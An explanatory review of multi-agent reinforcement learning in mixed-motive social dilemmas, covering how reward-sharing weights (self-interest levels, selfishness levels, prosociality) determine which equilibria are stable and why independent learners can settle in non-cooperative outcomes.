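# Local optima and non-cooperative equilibria in multi-agent reinforcement learning with mixed rewards

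## Learning agents, mixed rewards and the collective optimum

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what all of them do. Sometimes the agents share a single reward, and sometimes one agent's gain is another's loss. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Du, Leibo and colleagues call the many cases in between mixed-motive, meaning that each agent has its own reward and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

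Agents trained in mixed-motive environments often settle on behaviour that earns the group much less than it could have earned. A common remedy is a mixed reward, which trains each agent partly on its own earnings and partly on everyone else's. It works in some environments and at some mixtures. Training can also stall for reasons that have little to do with incentives, and distinguishing these failures from incentive problems requires terms from both machine learning and game theory.

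### How one agent learns

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action available to an agent, based on what the agent observes. A neural network usually computes those probabilities, so changing the policy means changing the network's parameters. An episode is one run of the environment, typically lasting one or two thousand time steps. The return is the sum of an agent's rewards over the episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count less. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an apple eaten 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as one eaten now. Discounting matters here because the rewards of cooperation tend to come late.

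Policy-gradient methods run episodes with the current policy, identify which actions led to a higher return than expected, and adjust the parameters slightly to make those actions more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that keeps each update small. PPO computes the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1.

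This kind of learning changes an agent's policy in small steps. It can stop at a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve for the agent while the other agents' policies stay fixed. A very different policy might earn far more reward, but the agent has no direct way to find this out through small steps.

### Several agents learning at once

The simplest way to train a group of agents is independent learning, in which each agent improves its own policy and treats the others as part of the environment. But the others are learning too, so this environment keeps changing. An action that earned a high reward a thousand episodes ago may earn a low one now, even though the rules are the same.

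Game theory's standard answer to where such a process can stop is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can raise its own training reward by changing only its own policy. Peysakhovich and Lerer, in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017), note that if independent learners settle on deterministic strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium. That claim is somewhat too strong for neural networks. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019), point out that gradient methods reliably find local optima but not global ones, so they define a local Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by slightly changing only its own policy. Their own method looks for stable fixed points instead, because learners drift away from some local Nash equilibria after a small joint disturbance.

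In a one-shot game with two actions, a local equilibrium is also a full equilibrium. Each agent's policy is a single probability, and its expected reward is a linear function of that probability, so if no small change to the policy improves the reward, no large change does either. Local and full equilibria can differ only when policies are richer, such as those that navigate a map or remember what a partner did.

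The collective return is the sum of all agents' original rewards over an episode, and the collective optimum is the joint behaviour that maximises it. Neither kind of equilibrium is defined in terms of the collective return, so a Nash equilibrium may coincide with the collective optimum or have a far lower collective return. It is called a non-cooperative equilibrium when its agents defect, in the sense defined below, and its collective return is below the optimum. "Trap" is a looser term for any behaviour short of the collective optimum at which training stops or nearly stops, whatever the cause.

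Each agent changes only its own parameters to increase its own reward, and each change alters how the other agents' rewards depend on their parameters. In general, the group therefore can't be treated as a single learner stuck at a poor local optimum. Letcher and colleagues give a minimal example with two agents, one controlling the number x and the other the number y. In terms of rewards, the first agent earns −xy and the second earns xy, so the gradient is −y for the first and x for the second. If both follow their gradients, then in the limit of very small steps x² + y² stays constant, and the pair circles the equilibrium at (0, 0) without reaching it. The two agents can't be climbing a single function, because its value would have to rise all the way round the circle and still be the same on returning to the starting point.

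Potential games are an exception. In a potential game, a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its own policy, and simultaneous learning amounts to climbing that function. The obvious example is a group in which everyone receives the same reward. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues proved in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) that independent policy-gradient learners in a class of multi-step potential games converge to a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. Which equilibrium they reach can depend on their starting policies. The set of starting policies that lead to a given equilibrium is its basin of attraction.

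### Social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, an individual's interests conflict with the group's. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Each cell gives the row agent's reward, then the column agent's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
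| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, with a total reward of 2, while the collective optimum is mutual cooperation, with a total of 6. If two independent learners start by choosing at random, their expected total is 4. Every small shift towards defection raises the expected reward of the agent that makes it, so both end up defecting and the total falls to 2. The agents do climb a common function here, but it is their combined probability of defecting rather than the collective return.

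Leibo and colleagues define the two-agent dilemma by inequalities between payoffs. Mutual cooperation must pay more than mutual defection, more than being the lone cooperator, and more than an even chance of being the exploiter or the exploited. There must also be greed (exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one), fear (mutual defection pays more than being exploited), or both. The prisoner's dilemma has both. A stag hunt has only fear, because two hunters together catch a stag, a lone hunter does badly, and foraging is safe. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual foraging are both Nash equilibria.

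In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two agents play repeatedly, and their policies may depend on earlier rounds. Suppose each agent cooperates until its partner first defects, then defects forever. With a discount factor γ per round, continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ), and defecting now is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when γ is 1/3 or more, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, although it is not one in a single round. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by cooperating with a partner who always defects.

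Most environments in this literature have no button marked "defect". Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the words cooperation and defection to whole policies, and test whether the returns from those policies satisfy the inequalities. For n agents, Willis, Du and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), require three things:

- the collective return is higher when an agent cooperates than when it defects, whatever the others do;
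- for every agent there is at least one situation in which defecting earns it more;
- every agent earns more under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection.

The opening condition excludes some stag hunts. In the stag hunts of Peysakhovich and Lerer's matrix experiments, foraging always earns 1 and hunting alone earns less than 1, so a lone hunter lowers the total payoff. These games satisfy the 2017 inequalities but not the 2025 definition, so a result about one class may not hold for the other.

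### The mixed reward

Willis and colleagues have each agent keep a share s of its own reward, its self-interest, and hand out the rest in equal parts to the other n − 1 agents. If R_i is what agent i earned in the environment, it trains on

R'_i = s R_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of R_j over all other agents j).

At s = 1, each agent trains only on its own reward, which is the individual reward. At s = 1/n, the factor in front of the others' rewards is (1 − 1/n)/(n − 1) = 1/n, so every agent trains on the group's average reward. This is the team reward, and it turns the environment into a shared-reward game, in which all agents optimize the same function.

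The exchange leaves the group's total reward unchanged. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward, so the kept portions sum to s times the total. Each agent's reward also goes to the n − 1 others with weight (1 − s)/(n − 1), which adds the remaining 1 − s times the total. The collective optimum is therefore the same joint behaviour at every s, but s changes which behaviour gives an individual agent the most reward, and hence where learning can stop. Willis and colleagues look for the self-interest level s*, the largest s at which every agent does better by cooperating whatever the others do.

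Other groups express the same idea differently. With two agents, Peysakhovich and Lerer train an agent on (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's, where α is a prosociality weight. In their five-agent experiments, they mix in the average reward of all five agents. Guo, Shi and colleagues report the ratio of a co-player's weight to the agent's own in *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of social-dilemma environments that runs on graphics processors.

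| Notation | In terms of s | Individual reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest s | s | 1 | 1/n |
| Prosociality α, on the partner's reward (two agents) | 1 − s | 0 | 1/2 |
| Prosociality α, on the group average (n agents) | n(1 − s)/(n − 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Ratio of a co-player's weight to one's own | (1 − s)/((n − 1)s) | 0 | 1 |

It is worth converting to s before comparing any two results, because the same α or ratio can describe different mixtures. An α of 0.5 on a partner's reward gives the full team reward for two agents, but an α of 0.5 on the group average with five agents gives s = 0.6, which is still fairly selfish. A ratio of 1/2 means s = 2/3 with two agents and s = 1/4 with seven. Willis and colleagues write their ratios the other way round, with an agent's own weight before its co-player's, so their 5:2 with seven agents means s = 5/17, or about 0.29. An apple is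 then worth 5/17 to the agent that eats it and 2/17 to each of the other six.

*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses a related method that does not fit in the table. Each agent has a social value orientation, which is a target angle between 0° (selfish) and 90° (altruistic). The observed angle is the arctangent of the ratio of the others' average reward to the agent's own, and the agent trains on its own reward minus a penalty proportional to the difference between the observed and target angles. Doubling everyone's reward does not change the penalty. An agent with a 45° target that earns as much as the others incurs a penalty if the others start to earn more. Under the mixed reward, by contrast, a co-player's gain always raises an agent's reward if s is below 1. No value of s reproduces the penalty for others'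 gains, so a 45° target does not mean "halfway to the team reward".

### Commons Harvest and Clean Up

Two grid worlds recur throughout this work. In both, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats and sees only the area around itself.

In Commons Harvest, apples grow in patches, and a harvested apple regrows only if others remain nearby. Guo and colleagues set the probability of regrowth at 0.025 with three or more apples in the neighbourhood, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none. Once an agent eats the last apple in a patch, no more grow there for the rest of the episode. That agent gets the whole benefit immediately, while all the agents share the loss of future apples. An agent benefits from restraint only later, and only if all the others hold back as well.

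In Clean Up, agents are tempted to contribute too little, rather than to take too much as in Commons Harvest. Apples grow in an orchard more slowly as pollution builds up in a nearby river, and in the version Willis and colleagues use, they stop growing once pollution reaches 40%. Agents can clean the river, but they have to leave the orchard to do it, and cleaning earns no reward in itself. Each agent would therefore do best to eat while another cleans.

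Clean Up also has a difficulty unrelated to selfishness, because even an agent alone in the environment can get stuck. When the river is badly polluted, an agent must clean for many consecutive steps before any apples appear, so a little more cleaning brings no reward. Willis and colleagues capped pollution at 40% when they tuned their learning settings on a single agent, so that any cleaning would produce some apples.

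The rules vary between versions. In the version by McKee and colleagues, agents can also fire a beam that reduces the target's reward by 50 and the user's by 1. The descriptions of the other two versions do not include this beam for either open harvesting or Clean Up. Raw returns from different papers are therefore not on the same scale, and comparisons are safest within a single set of experiments.

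### Training curves and seeds

A training curve plots return against the amount of training so far. For the questions here, the collective return is usually the useful one to plot, though McKee and colleagues also plot each agent's return separately. A flat curve shows that the return has stopped changing, but not whether the agents have reached the collective optimum, settled in a non-cooperative equilibrium or are just learning very slowly.

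Training involves many random choices, such as the network's initial parameters, the actions an agent tries, and where apples grow. A seed is the number that fixes these choices for one training run, and runs with different seeds are repeats of the same experiment. Willis and colleagues used five seeds, with 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps at each stage of training. To check their estimated self-interest levels, they plotted the mean across seeds with a 95% confidence interval. If some runs end in cooperation and others do not, the mean can be a value that no single run reached.

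## How the reward weighting decides which outcomes are stable

### A game with three zones

A game with two players and two actions is small enough to show exactly what the mixed reward does. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −1. The only change from the prisoner's dilemma above is that the cooperator gets −1 instead of 0 in this case, which has a surprisingly large effect.

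With two players, each agent trains on s times its own payoff plus 1 − s times its partner's. When both take the same action, they earn the same payoff, so mixing leaves it at 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one cooperates, the cooperator trains on −s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 5s, and the defector on 4s − (1 − s) = 5s − 1.

If its partner cooperates, an agent therefore gets a mixed reward of 3 from cooperating and 5s − 1 from defecting, so it does better by cooperating if s is below 0.8. If its partner defects, it gets 4 − 5s from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it does better by cooperating only if s is below 0.6. The second threshold is lower because cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, while cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's own payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by only 3. The agent must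 therefore put more weight on the partner's payoff to do better by cooperating with a defector.

| Self-interest s | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Mutual cooperation |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Cooperate | Defect | Mutual cooperation and mutual defection |
| Above 0.8 | Defect | Defect | Mutual defection |

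At s = 0.7, in the middle zone, the agents train on these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| Defect | 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Mixing the rewards removes greed (the incentive to defect against a cooperator) but leaves fear (the incentive to defect against a defector), which makes this a stag hunt. Even with a 30% stake in the other's reward, an agent that starts cooperating while the other defects sees its mixed reward fall from 1 to 0.5. If both are cooperating, the first to defect drops from 3 to 2.5. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation are therefore both equilibria, so runs with the same weighting can end with a collective return of 2 or 6. The agents' initial policies can decide which equilibrium they reach. Lowering s below 0.6 removes the mutual-defection equilibrium.

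### Why other games have a different middle

Two sums determine whether a prisoner's dilemma has a middle zone and what happens in it. The first is a player's total payoff from the two outcomes where both players choose the same action (here 3 + 1 = 4), and the second is the total from the two where they choose different actions (4 − 1 = 3). If the first sum is larger, as it is here, the middle zone has two equilibria. If the sums are equal, there is no middle zone. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both sums are 4, and each agent switches from defecting to cooperating at s = 0.75, whatever its partner does.

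If the two agents' rewards sum to more when their actions differ, the order of the two thresholds reverses. Suppose a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0, with 3 and 1 for the matching outcomes as before. An agent now does better by cooperating with a cooperator when s is below 0.6, and with a defector when s is below 0.8. At s = 0.7 the lone defector trains on 3.5 and the lone cooperator on 1.5, so each agent does better by doing the opposite of its partner. Game theorists call this pattern chicken, or hawk-dove. The stable outcomes have one cooperator and one defector, with a collective return of 5 out of a possible 6. The collective loss is much smaller than under mutual defection, although the same agent may be exploited every time.

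The payoff matrix in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games* (Szabó and Szolnoki, 2011) shows the reason most clearly. Its players put weight Q = 1 − s on a partner's income. When one player cooperates and the other defects, lowering s towards 1/2 brings their payoffs closer together without changing the sum. At s = 1/2, which is the team reward, each player gets half the sum. If half the sum is less than the payoff for mutual defection, mutual defection remains an equilibrium even under the team reward. The 2025 definition of a social dilemma excludes these games. If half the sum is more than the payoff for mutual cooperation, the collective optimum requires one player to defect.

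Szabó and Szolnoki also simulated players on a square grid who play against their neighbours, usually switching to the better reply but sometimes making a mistake. At s = 2/3, fewer games ended with everyone defecting than at s = 1. At s = 1/2, none did, and when mistakes were rare the grid settled into whichever arrangement had the highest total payoff, which in some games was a chessboard of cooperators and defectors. The mistakes probably help prevent universal defection, since mutual defection is still stable against a single player's change in some of those games. Lowering s below 1/2 can create new dilemmas. At s = 0, where players care only about their partner's income, some games that were harmless at s = 1 become dilemmas of excessive generosity.

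### Larger groups

In a public goods game, each of n players has one unit of money and can put any part of it into a common fund. The game multiplies the fund by k, a number between 1 and n, and shares the result equally among all the players. A contributed unit therefore returns k/n to everyone, including the contributor, who is left 1 − k/n worse off. Under the mixed reward, contributing one more unit changes the contributor's training reward by

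s(k/n − 1) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (n − 1) × k/n = k/n − s.

A player does better by contributing when s is below k/n. This threshold does not depend on what the others contribute, so there is no range of s in which universal contribution and universal defection are both stable. At k = 2, the threshold is 0.5 for four players and 0.2 for ten, so each of the ten has to give away more than 80% of its reward before contributing becomes the better choice.

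The agents are less self-sacrificing than the 80% suggests, because that weight is split among nine co-players. At the threshold, an agent in the group of four weighs its own reward three times as heavily as any one co-player's. In the group of ten, the ratio is 2.25. For a group of any size, it is at least k.

Larger groups need more sharing here because k is fixed, so a contribution creates the same total benefit regardless of group size. More generally, if cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by c and raises the others' combined reward by B, the agent does better by cooperating when s is below B/(B + (n − 1)c). If each act of cooperation instead adds b to every other player's reward, as sharing information might, then B is (n − 1)b and the threshold is b/(b + c) for any group size. Clean Up is probably closer to the fixed-total case, since a given amount of cleaning grows a limited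 number of apples and only one agent can eat each apple.

In their 2025 paper, Willis and colleagues describe a variant in which the fund multiplies the early part of each contribution by k₁ and the rest by a smaller k₂. Agents contribute everything when s is below k₂/n, and only the early part when s is between k₂/n and k₁/n. With five players, k₁ = 4, k₂ = 2 and the multiplier dropping after half a unit, each player earns 3 if all contribute everything, 2.5 if all contribute half and 1 if nobody contributes. When s is between 0.4 and 0.8, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute half. An experimenter who lowered s from 0.75 to 0.45 would therefore see no change in the collective return, and might wrongly conclude that the agents had already reached the optimum.

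### Measuring how much sharing a game needs

The self-interest level condenses all this into one number. For a game in which every agent chooses between cooperating and defecting, it is

s* = the largest s for which R'_i(cooperate, a) ≥ R'_i(defect, a), for every agent i and every combination a of the other agents' choices.

Here R'_i is agent i's training reward at that s. The published definition uses a strict inequality, but agents are typically indifferent at the threshold, in which case no largest value of s would satisfy it. If cooperating always raises the collective return, s* is at least 1/n, the value that gives the team reward. Adding a constant to all payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves s* unchanged.

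The worked game and the game with payoffs of 5 and 0 both have an s* of 0.6, but their middle zones are quite different, so s* gives no information about how bad outcomes are just above it.

Apt and Schäfer (2011) had earlier proposed an almost identical-sounding measure in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*. They add α times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff, and define the selfishness level as the smallest α at which some collective optimum is a Nash equilibrium. An agent with this reward behaves like one with s = (1 + α)/(1 + nα). In the worked game the selfishness level is 1/3, or s = 0.8, which marks the edge of the middle zone where mutual cooperation becomes stable. The other measure marks the opposite edge, s = 0.6, where mutual defection stops being stable.

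The range of weights between the two thresholds is the dangerous one for training agents. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, proved that a prisoner's dilemma modified at its selfishness level sometimes becomes a stag hunt. Their formula requires the lone cooperator's payoff to be zero. Adding 1 to every payoff in the worked game meets this condition and gives 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for cooperating alone. The modified game is a stag hunt because the payoff for mutual defection (2) exceeds the gain from exploiting a cooperator (5 − 4 = 1). Agents no longer benefit from exploiting a cooperator, but they may still defect for fear that the other agent will. For games with many states, they suggest calculating the level at each state where a dilemma arises and using the highest, so a single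 state with a strong temptation to defect can set the level for the whole environment.

Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal, but rejected this because often no finite α is enough. For example, if two players get 1 each when both choose A and nothing otherwise, both choosing B is an equilibrium at any α. Willis and colleagues can use their stronger requirement only because their definition of a social dilemma excludes games like this one.

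Group size can also affect the two measures differently. In the game where each cooperator gives b to every other player at a cost of c, the selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). With b = 2 and c = 1, it falls from 1 for two players to about 0.05 for eleven, and Apt and Schäfer conclude that the dilemma becomes less acute as the group grows. But the threshold for s is 2/3 in both groups. Eleven players need a smaller α mainly because α multiplies a much larger total.

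Mixing rewards can also bring players close to the optimum in a game whose selfishness level is infinite. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, each player takes a fraction x of a shared resource and earns x times the fraction left untaken. The group does best when the players take half in total. If two players each take 0.25 and one moves up to 0.26, that player gains 0.0024 and the group loses 0.0001, a ratio of 24 to 1. The ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks, so no finite α makes the optimum an equilibrium, and neither does any s above 1/n. But when all players use the same s, their total take in equilibrium is ns/(ns + 1), which approaches one half smoothly as s falls to 1/n. Two players still get 95% of the optimal return at s = 0.79, and seven players do at about 0.22. Where agents can cooperate by degrees, a nearly optimal return is a sensible target.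 Guo and colleagues use one when they look for the smallest exchange that gives at least 95% of the best return in their environments.

### When agents share unequally

So far, each agent has divided the reward it gives up evenly. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) also let each agent choose how much to give to whom. They define the general self-interest level over the arrangements that make cooperation every agent's best choice, whatever the others do. It is the highest value, across those arrangements, of the smallest share of its own reward that any agent keeps.

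In one example, three players form a ring. A player can defect and earn 1, or cooperate and give 3 to the next player. Each player keeps a fraction s of its own reward and splits the rest evenly between the other two. A cooperator therefore gives up s and gets back (1 − s)/2 of the 3, so cooperation is stable only if s is at most s* = 3/5. Half of what each player gives away goes to someone whose choice has no effect on the reward being shared. If each player instead gives only to the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it, s* rises to 3/4. In a ring of ten, s* is 1/4 with even sharing but still 3/4 with targeted sharing.

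The saving disappears if a cooperator's gift of 3 is split evenly among all the other players, because every player then affects every other equally. So a low s* may mean that the incentives are badly opposed, or only that even sharing is a wasteful way of aligning them. The general level distinguishes the two, but computing it becomes slow as players are added. Willis and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for optimising under constraints, which for n players has n × 2^(n−1) constraints on the agents' incentives. A laptop needed 86 seconds for 17 players, and each extra player roughly tripled the time.

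Unequal sharing can also select one of several equally good outcomes. The same paper has a three-player game in which the collective return is highest when exactly two cooperate. Both the game and a uniform s are symmetric across players, so at s = 3/5 all three outcomes with one defector are equilibria, and the players still have to settle who defects. Unequal transfers can make each player's role in one of these outcomes that player's best choice, although some players then keep only 3/11 of their own reward.

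### Efficient outcomes that no weight selects

Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021) point out in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* that optimizing a linear mixture of rewards cannot find some Pareto optimal outcomes, whatever the weights. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can earn more without somebody else earning less.

Suppose two agents can earn 10 and 0, 4 and 4, or 0 and 10. All three outcomes are Pareto optimal. An agent with self-interest s scores them at 10s, 4 and 10(1 − s). Whatever s is, one of the lopsided outcomes scores at least 5, so no weighting makes the even outcome score highest. The even outcome could still be an equilibrium if neither agent can raise its score by changing its behavior alone. If the agents can take turns getting the 10, they average 5 each, which is better than 4. The limitation is serious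 only when they can't take turns and the designer cares about equality as well as the total.

Ivanov and colleagues saw this kind of inequality in training. Their fully social agents sometimes channelled all the reward to one agent, while agents with some self-interest did not give up their own reward in this way. In some cases the less social agents earned more in total. A lower s is therefore not always better, even when it is low enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

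*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) replaces payoffs with their logarithms before adding them, so that an extra unit counts for more when it goes to an agent that has little. It then calculates how much weight an agent must put on its partner's log payoff, relative to its own, for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium. Like the selfishness level, this weight identifies where cooperation becomes stable, but mutual defection may also be stable. Doubling one player's payoffs does not change the required weight, which is useful when agents' rewards have no common scale. Adding a constant does change it, and logarithms require positive payoffs. The worked game includes a payoff of −1, so it needs a constant added first. Adding 2 to every payoff gives a required weight of 0.11, and adding 3 gives 0.14, although the game is strategically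 the same.

### Memory and patience

The three zones describe agents that make a single choice. If agents meet repeatedly and remember what happened, cooperation can be stable at higher values of s.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes this point with the folk theorem for infinitely repeated games. Under the theorem, almost any feasible combination of average payoffs can be an equilibrium if the players are sufficiently patient and each gets more than the others could hold it down to. Garrido-Merchán interprets this as a result about which policies an agent's network can represent. In a repeated matrix game, policies that ignore the past can only repeat an equilibrium of the single round. One bit of memory is enough to represent the earlier policy of punishing a first defection forever.

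Two agents with that policy can sustain cooperation if the discount factor γ is at least the gain from exploiting a cooperator, divided by the difference between the payoffs for exploiting and for mutual defection. With the mixed reward in the worked game, this ratio is (5s − 4)/(5s − 2). The required γ falls from 1/3 at s = 1 to 0.2 at s = 0.9 and zero at s = 0.8. More patient agents therefore need less reward sharing to sustain cooperation, and 0.8 is a firm limit only for agents that have no memory or give little weight to future rewards.

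Agents may need to be more patient to sustain cooperation with a more forgiving policy. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, so a partner can exploit it by alternating between defecting and cooperating. With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, Garrido-Merchán finds that permanent punishment supports cooperation from γ = 1/2, but tit-for-tat only from 2/3. In the worked game, 1/3 is enough for both. The difference again depends on the two sums, because alternating is the more tempting deviation when the outcomes in which players differ have the larger sum.

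Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium above s = 0.6, however patient the agents are, and the folk theorem also weakens the guarantee below 0.6. At s = 0.55, an agent can always secure 1.25 per round by cooperating, and mutual cooperation gives 3. But if the agents are patient enough, a pattern of play that averages only slightly more than 1.25 can also be an equilibrium, provided each punishes the other for departing from it. Independent learners seem unlikely to reach such an arrangement by chance. For a known, finite number of rounds, Willis and colleagues (2023) argue that s* is the same as for one round, because threats are empty in the last round, therefore also in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Agents that can't tell how many steps are left may be unable to follow that reasoning.

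Garrido-Merchán concludes that a reported cooperation rate depends on the agents' memory and discount factor at least as much as on the learning algorithm. If so, comparing an algorithm whose network has memory with one whose network has none doesn't test the algorithms fairly. The argument applies best to repeated matrix games, where only memory records the past. In Commons Harvest, an empty patch also records overharvesting, and a memoryless agent can respond to it. The agents in the 2025 experiments of Willis and colleagues also had a recurrent network, so the self-interest levels measured there are for agents that could, in principle, reward and punish each other.

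## Why learning can settle in the worse of two stable outcomes

### How a small doubt grows

In the worked game at s = 0.7, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Cooperating gives an agent 0.5 more than defecting if its partner cooperates and 0.5 less if its partner defects, so cooperating is better only if the partner cooperates more than half the time.

Suppose both agents begin by cooperating 45% of the time. Cooperating then earns each of them 0.05 less on average than defecting, so both policies shift slightly towards defection. Once both have fallen to 40%, the incentive to defect has doubled to 0.1. They end at mutual defection and earn 1 each, although both would have earned 3 at the other equilibrium. If they start at 55% instead, the same feedback leads them to mutual cooperation.

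For any s, if the partner cooperates with probability p, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is

p(4 − 5s) + (1 − p)(3 − 5s) = p − (5s − 3).

Cooperation therefore gives an agent more reward than defection when p is above p* = 5s − 3. This threshold rises from 0 at s = 0.6 to 1 at s = 0.8, the two edges of the middle zone. If both agents cooperate with probability exactly p*, neither can gain by changing, so this is a third equilibrium. It is unstable because a small joint shift in either direction starts the feedback.

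Peysakhovich and Lerer explain the spiral with agents that each hold a belief about their partner, choose the best reply to it, and revise that belief after each round. Policy-gradient agents can produce the same feedback without explicit beliefs, because the partner's behaviour determines which actions bring reward.

### Basins of attraction and risk dominance

If both agents start with the same probability of cooperating, they learn mutual cooperation when that probability is above p*. This range is the basin of attraction of mutual cooperation. If the starting probability is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, a fraction 1 − p* = 4 − 5s of runs ends in cooperation.

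Two agents may also start with different probabilities, one above p* and one below. At first, the agent above p* cooperates less because its partner cooperates too little, while the agent below p* cooperates more because its partner cooperates enough. If both follow the gradient of their cooperation probabilities in very small steps and at the same speed, the outcome depends on whether the average of their starting probabilities is above or below p*. The average of two independent draws tends to be closer to 0.5 than a single draw, so the more likely outcome becomes even more likely.

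| Self-interest s | Threshold p* | Runs ending in cooperation, same start | Runs ending in cooperation, independent starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 25% | 12.5% |

A newly initialised neural network usually gives all its actions similar probabilities, so almost every run of the one-shot game would start near 0.5. Raising s from 0.68 to 0.72 could then turn nearly universal cooperation into nearly universal defection. It is harder to say where a run starts in a grid world, where random movement may resemble neither cooperation nor defection.

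In a symmetric game of this kind, the equilibrium with the larger basin is called risk-dominant. Its action does better against a partner equally likely to choose either action. Cooperation is risk-dominant if p* is below 0.5, which in the worked game means s is below 0.7. (A footnote in the 2017 paper by Peysakhovich and Lerer first gives this inequality the wrong way round.) Mutual cooperation is payoff-dominant, meaning that both agents earn more there than at the other equilibrium. Between s = 0.7 and s = 0.8, cooperation is payoff-dominant but defection is risk-dominant. Results in evolutionary game theory indicate that large populations with rare mutations favour the risk-dominant outcome, however much better the alternative pays.

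The size of a basin depends on payoffs that occur at neither equilibrium. If a lone cooperator in the worked game got −2 instead of −1, p* at s = 0.7 would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The payoffs at both equilibria would stay the same, but fewer runs would reach the better equilibrium.

### What one prosocial agent can do

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved in 2017 that in a stag hunt, the basin of mutual hunting grows as either agent becomes more prosocial. Let h be the payoff when both hunt, m when both forage, c for foraging while the partner hunts, and g for hunting alone. An agent that puts weight α on its partner's reward prefers to hunt when the partner hunts with a probability above

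p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

Since c is larger than g, raising α lowers the threshold. With α = 1 − s and the payoffs of the worked game, the formula gives 5s − 3. The theorem also shows that if one agent's α is high enough, mutual hunting is the only outcome at which learning can settle, because that agent hunts whatever its partner does and the partner's best reply is to hunt too.

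In their matrix experiments, hunting together gave each agent 2 and foraging always gave 1, while the payoff for hunting alone varied. They trained pairs by policy gradient from random starting policies, with each agent either selfish (α = 0) or fully prosocial (α = 0.5). Full prosociality halves an agent's threshold p* here. If a lone hunter gets −2, for example, p* falls from 0.75 to 0.375. One prosocial agent helped a pair almost as much as two did. The prosocial agent starts to hunt at a lower p, so its partner meets a hunter more often, which soon pushes p past the partner's higher threshold.

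Prosociality made hunting more likely in these pairs but did not guarantee it, because under the formula, when foraging yields the same reward whatever the partner does, p* reaches zero only at α = 1, where an agent ignores its own reward. Mutual foraging is still an equilibrium for two fully prosocial agents, who share a team reward.

In groups of five, the effect of one prosocial agent depended on who played with whom. Each agent chose a single action and played it against all its neighbours. In a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone would hunt. In a fully connected network, making one agent prosocial had little effect. This makes sense because each outer agent in the star has only the central agent as a partner, whereas each agent in the fully connected network has four partners. If one of them always hunts and the other three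 forage, only 25% of that agent's neighbours hunt.

Five prosocial agents did little better in a weak-link game. Each player chose an effort from 0 to 5 and earned A times the lowest effort in the group minus its own effort. Under the mixed reward, raising one's effort by one unit changes the expected training reward by AP − s, where P is the probability that all four others already put in at least the new level and s is the weight on one's own effort. If the others choose their efforts at random, P for the step from 4 to 5 is (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296. The step therefore raises the expected training reward only if A is above 1,296 for selfish agents, or above about 259 under the team reward. Sharing rewards lowers s but leaves P unchanged, so the extra effort is still just as unlikely to raise the group's minimum.

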